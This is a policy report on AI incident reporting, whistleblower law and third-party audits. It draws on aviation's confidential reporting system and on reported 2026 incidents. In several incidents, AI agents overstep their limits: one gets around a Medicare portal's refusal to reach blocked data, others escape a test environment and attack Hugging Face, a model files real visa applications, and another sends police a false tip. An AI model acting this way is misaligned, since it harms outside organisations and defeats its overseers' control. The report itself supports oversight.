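Governments also have to punish companies much more heavily for concealing an incident than for the incident itself. Suppose an incident carries a fine of $10 million and concealing it adds only $1 million. If there are no other costs, a company that reports the incident pays $10 million for certain, while one that conceals it pays $11 million only if someone finds out. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery exceeds about 91%. If the law halves the original fine for companies that report promptly, the threshold falls to about 45%. In this example, the discount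 encourages honest reporting far more than a slightly larger fine would.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation goes further and lets people who report a mistake escape most penalties. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

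The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, and the FAA pays for most of it.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports. NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots or controllers, read each report and may call the sender with questions. They remove names and other identifying details, and send back the part of the form that identifies the sender, stamped with the date as proof that the sender filed a report. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it.

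Senders get two kinds of protection. FAA rules bar the agency from using a report in enforcement, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if

- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident
- it did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
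- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

For a pilot who has made an honest mistake, reporting it therefore has few drawbacks beyond the time it takes to write the report. The report is also insurance in case the FAA finds out another way, so it is worthwhile even if the chance of that is small.

NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a sender's identity. Researchers can search a public database of the anonymous reports, but they can't use it to measure how often something happens, because people choose whether to report and have more reason to do so when they fear a penalty. No one can say how many accidents ASRS has prevented either, because training, cockpit equipment and air traffic control improved during the same decades. But the number of reports shows that many people will admit mistakes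 when they trust the recipient.

Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database for AI incidents at NIST, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), together with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. Combining the two makes sense, because ASRS doesn't protect people who report accidents or crimes. The voluntary database would suit near misses.

Reports would be harder to keep anonymous in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have misread the same chart, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a few technical details could identify the company. An AI reporting system could delay its reports or combine several into one, though it would lose some speed and detail. It might also work better if individual engineers could report to it, since a company's managers would otherwise decide which near misses to report.

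Like NASA, NIST doesn't regulate the industry. But it is part of the Commerce Department, and in 2026 the White House reportedly ordered NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing assessments. Companies out of favour with the administration might hesitate to report their mistakes to NIST. Congress could reduce this fear by barring other agencies from using the reports for enforcement, much as the FAA's rule does.

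### Protection for employees who speak out

Whistleblower protection works by raising the chance of discovery. Suppose 20 employees know about a hidden failure, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If protection raises each employee's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 64%. For the company facing a $1 million fine and a $30 million loss of trust, that is enough to make reporting the cheaper choice. Real colleagues influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a small increase in each employee's willingness to report can still make a failure much harder to hide.

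California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Those activities don't have to be illegal, which matters because the industry has few binding safety rules. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

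Under California's SB 53, if an employee who has suffered retaliation shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This strongly protects the people it covers, but an engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers suspected violations of the law. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors or disclosures to journalists.

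New York's general labour law is broader in this respect. Since 2022 it has protected former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff, and it covers reports of both suspected violations and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. In the EU, the AI Act extends the Union's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. They can go to an authority without telling their employer first, and an employer that then punishes them has to prove that it had another reason. A researcher in San Francisco might struggle to enforce these EU rights against an American employer.

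Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. As introduced, it would also cover contractors and former employees, and it would protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Neither California nor New York requires a company to report a theft of model weights until the theft has injured someone, so before then an employee might be the only person with a reason to tell the government.

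Legal protection also has to clearly override private contracts, because few employees would risk most of their savings on their own reading of a whistleblower law. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

Protection from dismissal doesn't make up for a damaged career either, especially when only a few companies do the same kind of work. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, addresses this by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The same percentages of California's maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, probably less than many senior AI researchers would risk by speaking out. Rewards large enough to offset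 that risk would require much larger fines.

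## How quickly did governments learn of the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems and sent false information to public authorities. Governments usually found out from the companies, often weeks or months later. The table gives the dates for five incidents. A dash means the date is unclear.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the affected body learned of it | When a government learned of it | First public disclosure |
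|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, 24 September |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | – | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | – | – | – | Anthropic, 30 July |
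| An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 8 October | US officials, 9 October |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip | – | Probably late September | – | – | Philadelphia police and Anthropic, by 9 October |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. EU officials say OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their July disclosures before the public heard. In OpenAI's case, this can only mean before the public knew who the attacker was, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. A July report by Anadolu Agency says Anthropic's three breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations going back to April. If the first breach was in April, the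 public learned of it between 91 and 120 days later.

The table can include only incidents that somebody noticed, and it covers a small sample of those. By early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. CNA reports that AI companies disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had discovered them.

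### Where the time went

The Medicare breach has the fullest record, because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them in a timeline. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australian time, 83 days before 10 September. Counting from 18 June, the date in San Francisco, gives 84 days but mixes American and Australian dates.

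| Who did not yet know | Period, in Australian time | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Services Australia, which runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI's team had documented the breach by 12 August and may have known about it earlier, so detection took at most 54 days and notification took at least 29. Slow detection still probably accounts for more than half of the total delay.

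OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. When the portal refused it some of the data, the agent found a way around the block. OpenAI's monitoring still had gaps at the time, and nobody there noticed. The company found the breach in a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025, covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Searching old records on this scale is a poor substitute for detecting a breach as it happens. If Hugging Face had not caught its intruders, OpenAI might have found the Medicare breach much later or not at all.

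Anthropic was also slow to notice the visa applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It did so once in May and 19 times in August. Anthropic discovered this in late September, roughly four to five months after the first application and three weeks to two months after the others. The State Department processed none of the applications and says the model did not compromise its systems.

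Once a company knows about an incident, it chooses how long to wait before reporting it. OpenAI waited at least 29 days before emailing Services Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That is a reasonable explanation for a delay of a few days, since a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time and may accuse the wrong model, but it is less convincing for four weeks. The email described the breach in a few sentences, and Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated". He now accepts that a company should inform the victim even if it has only partial information.

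Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October, one to two and a half weeks after it found the applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives no explanation for the interval.

Slow detection and slow notification need different remedies. A legal deadline of 72 hours, counted from 12 August, would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. OpenAI says it has now improved both detection and notification. Kwon said that an alarm now sounds if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is a great improvement on 83 days, but it is a single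 case, and it happened when OpenAI was about to face a parliamentary hearing on the subject.

OpenAI has also set itself rules for telling the public about incidents. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the rules in mid-September, along with six more incidents. According to an email from an Australian ministerial aide who had read the news coverage, OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that needed a minor investigation within twelve. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August. The six-day deadline is weak because OpenAI decides when an incident is "ready", and therefore when the six days begin.

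### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI's email about a "security vulnerability" reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Nobody read it until the daily inbox check on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline.

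The agency had treated the message like any other report of a software flaw, which is roughly how OpenAI had presented it. Kwon said that his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That route was adequate for repairing the portal, but much less suitable for telling a government that an AI agent had broken into one of its systems, which had never happened in Australia before. The country's AI Safety Institute, founded earlier in 2026, heard of the breach only on 19 September, just after a minister's aide had asked the agency whether it had involved the institute and pointed out that people would want to know when the institute was told.

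A reporting duty therefore needs a named recipient as well as a deadline. California and New York have each named one office to receive reports. In Australia, OpenAI had to choose an address itself, and the message it sent there took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Officials also influenced when the public found out, and a company's prompt report to the government is only useful to the public if the government passes it on. On 18 September, the minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. Governments often ask for silence while attackers can still exploit a flaw, but the portal had been offline for three days by then.

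### What the Australian inquiry heard

Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken far too long to report it. He set up a task force to review how the government handles such incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he also knew of three other Australian sites that OpenAI's models might have visited, and that his deputy, Richard Marles, called those contacts entirely normal. By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites. Ministers had reassured the public before anyone knew the full extent of the agents' activity.

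On that day, a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in Sydney. The committee made no findings at the hearing, but Kwon apologised and said OpenAI should have told the affected bodies much sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email.

This last admission is relevant to whether companies will report incidents when they have little fear of being caught. OpenAI did report, which is evidence against the most cynical view of its motives. But the company was then reviewing thousands of terabytes of records and had other victims to notify. Many employees presumably knew of the review's findings, so hiding one breach would have been harder than usual.

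Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case involving Australian government sites. The committee could not check this. Anthropic had by then discovered the visa applications, which it reported to the State Department two days after the hearing. The later news did not contradict Orr's answer, which, as the press reported it, was about Australian sites. But a committee that hears only about its own country can easily underestimate how often a company's models misbehave.

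After the breach, both OpenAI and the Australian government were more favourable to regulation. The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome "clear expectations". Information Age says the breach has strengthened the case for the AI safety legislation the government wants to introduce in 2027.

### Did the law require any of these reports?

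Existing law probably did not require companies to report most of the incidents. California's SB 53 was in force throughout, but none of the five incidents is known to have caused the injuries or catastrophic damage that would have required a report. The only other provision that might have applied covers models that deceive their developer. The attack on Hugging Face is the most likely to have met that test, because the agents broke out of their test environment. But they could have broken out without deceiving OpenAI, which would have been the first to judge whether they had deceived it. California would keep any report OpenAI filed confidential. New York's law was not yet in force, and there was no federal duty to report incidents.

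The EU's rules come closer to covering these incidents because they include serious cyber breaches that injure nobody, but lawyers disagree about whether the rules applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. The case for reporting the Medicare breach to the EU is weaker still, because an unreleased model broke into an Australian system. Whether Anthropic had to report its three breaches depends largely on whether the models were already on the European market when the company tested them. If they were, the AI Act's exclusion for testing would not apply. The visa applications and the false tip would hardly count as serious incidents.

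In Australia, the minister's briefing note said that the breach had no regulatory implications. The government later began to consider whether the hack had broken Australian law, but an intruder who commits a crime isn't necessarily obliged to report it.

A simpler rule would require a company to report whenever its model enters someone else's system without permission, however small the damage. This would clearly cover the incidents involving the Medicare portal, Hugging Face and the three organisations in the Anthropic case. It would not cover the visa applications, because anyone could use the form. To cover those, legislators would have to extend the rule to false submissions to public authorities, or more generally to any significant action outside a model's task that affects outsiders.

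In Congress, reaction to Anthropic's July disclosure focused on stopping dangerous models. CFO Dive reports that Representative Lori Trahan called for hearings and said, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system." She sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Department suspend work on an advanced model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". A breach like the one in Australia would almost certainly not meet that standard.

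### "Not optional"

The White House's testing framework of August 2026 also had no process for companies to report publicly on harm done by models before release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The few companies that had seen the framework were relying largely on memory for its contents.

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days later, after Anthropic had told it about the misuse of government systems, the task force said in a statement to Axios that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that this process "is not optional". It also demanded full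 cooperation with federal and state law enforcement and said that the government would not tolerate delayed notification.

The wording is firm but omits nearly everything a company would need to comply. It does not define an incident, so a company cannot tell whether a failed attempt to leave a test environment counts. "Immediately" could mean after the event or after its discovery, and for the first visa application those dates were at least three and a half months apart. The statement also doesn't name the office that should receive the report. Curi and colleagues note that it doesn't explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it.

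The legal basis is just as thin. The statement calls notification a national security obligation and refers to the government's duty to protect its systems, but cites no law. It also mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, apparently the White House Accord of 29 September, which is voluntary. Trump signed an executive order on the same day, but it mainly tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, finds that the order imposes no obligations on private parties and contains no penalties. A statement to a news organisation cannot create a legal obligation by itself, because the executive branch generally needs authority from Congress to bind private companies.

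Clayton nearly conceded this himself. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on 17 October he cited the visa applications as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting. If the government was still considering a mandatory rule then, it did not have one eight days earlier.

Companies may still obey the demand. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's vice chairs, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against firms that deceive consumers. It could pursue a company that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one. Arnold & Porter add that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for firms that never made them. The administration has also already used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's models, so companies may not want to risk the unspecified consequences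 of doing what "will not be tolerated." But officials can apply such pressure selectively, to companies they dislike, more easily than they could a published rule with a fixed fine.

### What followed the statement

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. The charter gives it no new powers, judging by a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The task force is to review how the government receives reports of hacks and other incidents, and to recommend a stronger federal response "under existing authorities". Officials told the Journal that AI risks would still be managed mainly through industry.

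*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says that adopting the charter started a 120-day period that would end on 12 February 2027. The task force can extend it. Members also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. They asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and vice chair, to design a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

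The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published the most useful text so far, a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these actions compromise the limits its operator has set for its task or for human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

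This definition requires no injury or minimum damage. The Medicare breach would meet it easily, and 20 applications to the State Department probably would too. The voluntary federal text therefore covers the incidents of 2026 much better than the binding laws of California and New York do. However, if an outsider tricks an agent into breaking into a system, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident. Companies would need to report it as an ordinary cyberattack, but they may not know at first which kind of incident it is.

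The practices also advise companies to tell everyone affected, meet any duties to inform the authorities and publish details where appropriate, according to iXBT's *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian summary. They call for companies to report as early as possible and share lessons that could help others. OpenAI's email to Services Australia would not have followed the advice on timing, but companies face no penalty for ignoring the practices.

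By the task force's meeting on 12 November, the emphasis had moved from threats to incentives. CNA cites an administration spokesperson as saying that Michael had described progress on national reporting standards. Members had also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk's *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* (2026), an Egyptian newspaper's summary of a Bloomberg report, instead describes AI companies as the beneficiaries. It reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that these companies would report serious ones.

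Protecting a bank that reports an attack by someone else's AI agent is easy to justify because the bank is a victim. The company that ran the agent may be at fault, but protecting it could also bring in more reports, as aviation's experience suggests. Whether those reports came sooner would depend on the terms of the protection. American pilots keep their protection only if they report within ten days. If an AI company could wait a month to report and still be protected, it would have little reason to hurry.

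The task force met AI companies again in December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to dates for carrying out the Accord and promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. None of these dates concerns incident reports.

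## Can private auditors check companies on the government's behalf?

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors, and Illinois will require large developers to hire them from 2028. An audit is an independent examination of a company's claims or controls that ends in a signed opinion. Governments have long let private accountants examine companies' financial reports instead of sending officials to do it. A similar arrangement for AI could help a government with a small testing agency, such as that of the United States, find out whether companies' reports are accurate. But the company normally chooses the auditor, pays them and controls what they can see, so the auditor has reasons to be lenient.

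### What an audit would examine

A compliance audit checks whether a company does what the law and its own safety policy require, such as monitoring every training run or finishing certain tests before a release. A risk assessment checks how dangerous the company's models are and whether its safeguards are good enough. The difference matters because a company can easily pass a compliance audit if its safety policy requires little.

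Both depend on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors learn too little if they can only send a model requests and read its answers. With the weights, they can study how the model reaches an answer, build stronger attacks, and train it further to bring out skills it doesn't normally show. Documents and data from the model's development help them decide where to look for problems. The table extends this idea to a company's staff and working systems.

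| Access to | What an auditor could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model, through queries | Whether known attacks get past the safeguards | Skills that refusals conceal |
| A version without safeguards | What a thief could do with the model | Skills the model deliberately conceals |
| The weights | Whether further training brings out more skills | How the company trains and uses the model |
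| Internal documents and test results | Whether public safety reports match the company's own findings | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Staff, in confidence | Whether people follow the written rules, and which warnings managers rejected | Problems the staff haven't noticed |
| Training and monitoring systems | Whether monitoring covers every run | Runs on systems the auditor doesn't know about |

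To find the gap in OpenAI's monitoring in July 2026, an auditor would have needed the company's list of runs and a way to confirm that the list was complete. No test of a finished model could have found the gap.

Wider access also makes a leak more damaging. A company can reduce this danger by having auditors work on its premises, using its computers, under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors then depend on the company to show them the right model and the full logs, so they need to be able to question engineers without a manager in the room.

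### The White House Accord, clause by clause

The Accord's text fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its four clauses describe layers of control, and on 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on the dates below, as CNA (2026) reported.

| Clause | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
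| 2. Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| 3. Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| 4. Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the controls, receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | The companies "will aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

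The first clause covers the kind of accident that had embarrassed several signatories during the summer. The second describes an arrangement like a bank's internal audit department, whose staff check other employees' work but answer to the same management.

The third clause leaves a lot open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor appointed by the government or a single way of testing. Google's auditor might spend months with its engineers while Meta's reads a set of documents, and both companies could say they had kept their promise. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may narrow such differences over time.

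Each company also has to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards, so at first the auditor may have little to check the company against. The auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be judging controls it had helped design.

The fourth clause could be the strongest, because directors can overrule a chief executive and engineers usually can't. It is weaker at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors. The fourth clause also has the least strict deadline.

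Auditors under the Accord report to the board committee, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the Accord's four clauses requires anyone to send the findings to the government or publish them. The auditors therefore work for the company, and officials will learn only what the company chooses to tell them. The text states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. When President Trump signed the Accord, he said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

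### Illinois requires audits, California regulates auditors

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. It was the first American law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The audit requirement applies to large developers, which the law defines by the same computation and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53.

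Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and the company must give them all the materials they reasonably need. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a Californian analysis that compares the two states, lists what their report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law
- any material departures from it, with the reasons and recommended improvements
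- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority
- who conducted the audit, what conflicts of interest they had and how the auditing firm dealt with them
- the methods they used and the information they reviewed
- the signature of the lead auditor.

The description of methods and information may be the most useful item, because it would show an official whether the auditor inspected the monitoring system or only read the company's account of it.

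The public gets a redacted summary. The full report goes to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). So Illinois officials should receive an outside auditor's findings every year, which neither the Accord nor California's SB 53 guarantees.

This is mainly a compliance audit. The company still writes its own safety framework, and the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the company's models are safe. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the law would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection would be stronger if the law required a risk assessment. An auditor can check the record to see whether a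 company reviewed its framework within the past year, but needs judgement to decide whether its senior safety staff have real authority.

There may also be too few auditors. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill, argued that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. Four California business associations, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" in a letter about a different bill. Both could be right, since accounting firms know how to test controls but may have few people who can investigate an AI agent, while specialist firms can investigate agents but may have few people who can test controls. Legislators postponed the start from 2027 to 2028, which gives both kinds of firm time to hire.

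Annual audits are infrequent compared with how often AI companies release models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and had GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale by mid-November. An auditor who came once a year could miss the entire time a model was the company's newest, and would learn more from examining how the company makes release decisions than from testing whichever model was on sale that month.

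California took the opposite course and regulated the auditors first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, and neither requires an AI developer to undergo an audit. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone in California must register before conducting an audit of AI controls needed for compliance with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors will have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

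AB 1405 also limits conflicts of interest. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or take on a client if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Someone who had important responsibility for a subject at the company can't audit that subject for 12 months afterward. CalMatters reports that auditors also can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Auditing firms can't punish employees who report violations, and a firm that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

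SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary status for auditors. The state may designate an auditor as an "independent verification organization" if the auditor can show expertise in assessing AI risks. The company under assessment may pay the auditor at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If somebody later sues an AI company over harm, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts will have to decide what this means, but the prospect of a better defence may persuade some companies to pay for an audit that the law doesn't require.

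| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Make large developers undergo audits | Register auditors and keep them independent | Identify auditors with proven expertise |
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result |
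| Who gets the findings? | State officials; the public gets a summary | The client, unless another law says otherwise | The client; auditors report yearly to the state on their methods and funding |
| Penalty | Up to $3 million, which only the attorney general can seek | Removal from the register and referral to enforcement authorities | Loss of the special status |

On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to speed up. The criteria for the special status are now due by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two different dates for the opening of the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Even on the later date, California would have its list of auditors before Illinois's first annual audits were complete. A company that had to comply in both states could then choose an auditor from California's list, though Illinois doesn't require it to.

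### Licensed private regulators

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed giving private firms a larger role in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their system would work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
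2. It licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve this outcome.
3. Every company in the industry has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulator writes detailed rules for its clients and checks that they follow them.
5. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators and public agencies lack the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules, and that self-regulation doesn't hold companies to democratic decisions. Private regulators could pay for expertise, and competition would reward those that found cheaper or better ways to check a model. The government would still decide how much risk to accept.

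Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, so the system depends on the government's supervision in the last step. Supervision is easier in some fields than in others. The 2019 paper uses the example of attacks that mislead the AI in commercial drones. If one regulator's clients had many more crashes than another's, officials would notice fairly soon.

Catastrophes caused by frontier models would be much rarer than drone crashes, and therefore a poor measure of a regulator's work. Suppose that six companies operate for five years without one. If the years are independent, this record of 30 company-years is still statistically consistent with a risk of

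1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

per company per year, which few governments would accept. Officials would have to judge regulators by near misses or by repeating some of their tests. Near misses come largely from companies' own reports, so the government would again depend on the industry for information. Repeated tests would require a capable public agency.

The first version of California's SB 813 came close to this idea. It would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. Participation would have been voluntary, unlike in Hadfield and Clark's system, but developers would have had a strong reason to take part. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the reward as immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a certified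 model. A later version offered a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

Under either reward, a careless certificate would have made it harder for people harmed by the model to win compensation. The final law has no certificates and no presumption. A later draft would have set up a state commission to write safety standards, but legislators removed the commission in August 2026. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the removal but still considered the new category of auditors premature. Without a state standard, auditors with the special status still have to choose many of the criteria they use to assess companies.

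The draft Great American AI Act in Congress is now closer to the original idea. CAISI would license the verifiers, set rules on their conflicts of interest and discipline verifiers that broke the rules. Large developers would have to use a verifier every six months and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. The verifier would examine whether the developer had complied and whether its framework and risk reduction were adequate. CAISI would receive the results and could refer problems to the attorney general. Unlike an auditor under the Accord, a verifier licensed under this draft would be working on the government's behalf.

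### Evaluators inside the company

A company can change a model many times between two audits. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for a long period, could follow those changes as they happen. On 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the Indian news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

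The value of these pledges depends on who employs the evaluators, which systems they can access and whom they may tell about a problem. Anthropic had addressed these points in a proposed law in June, which the Assembly Committee quotes. Under the proposal, an evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and receive reasonable answers to relevant questions. In a published review, it would then say whether it agreed with the company's main claims and considered the redactions appropriate. Trade secrets and national security matters would stay confidential, but the company generally couldn't stop the evaluator from publishing criticism. These rights would make an embedded evaluator a serious check on the company, whereas an evaluator who needed approval for every sentence would mostly help the company's public relations.

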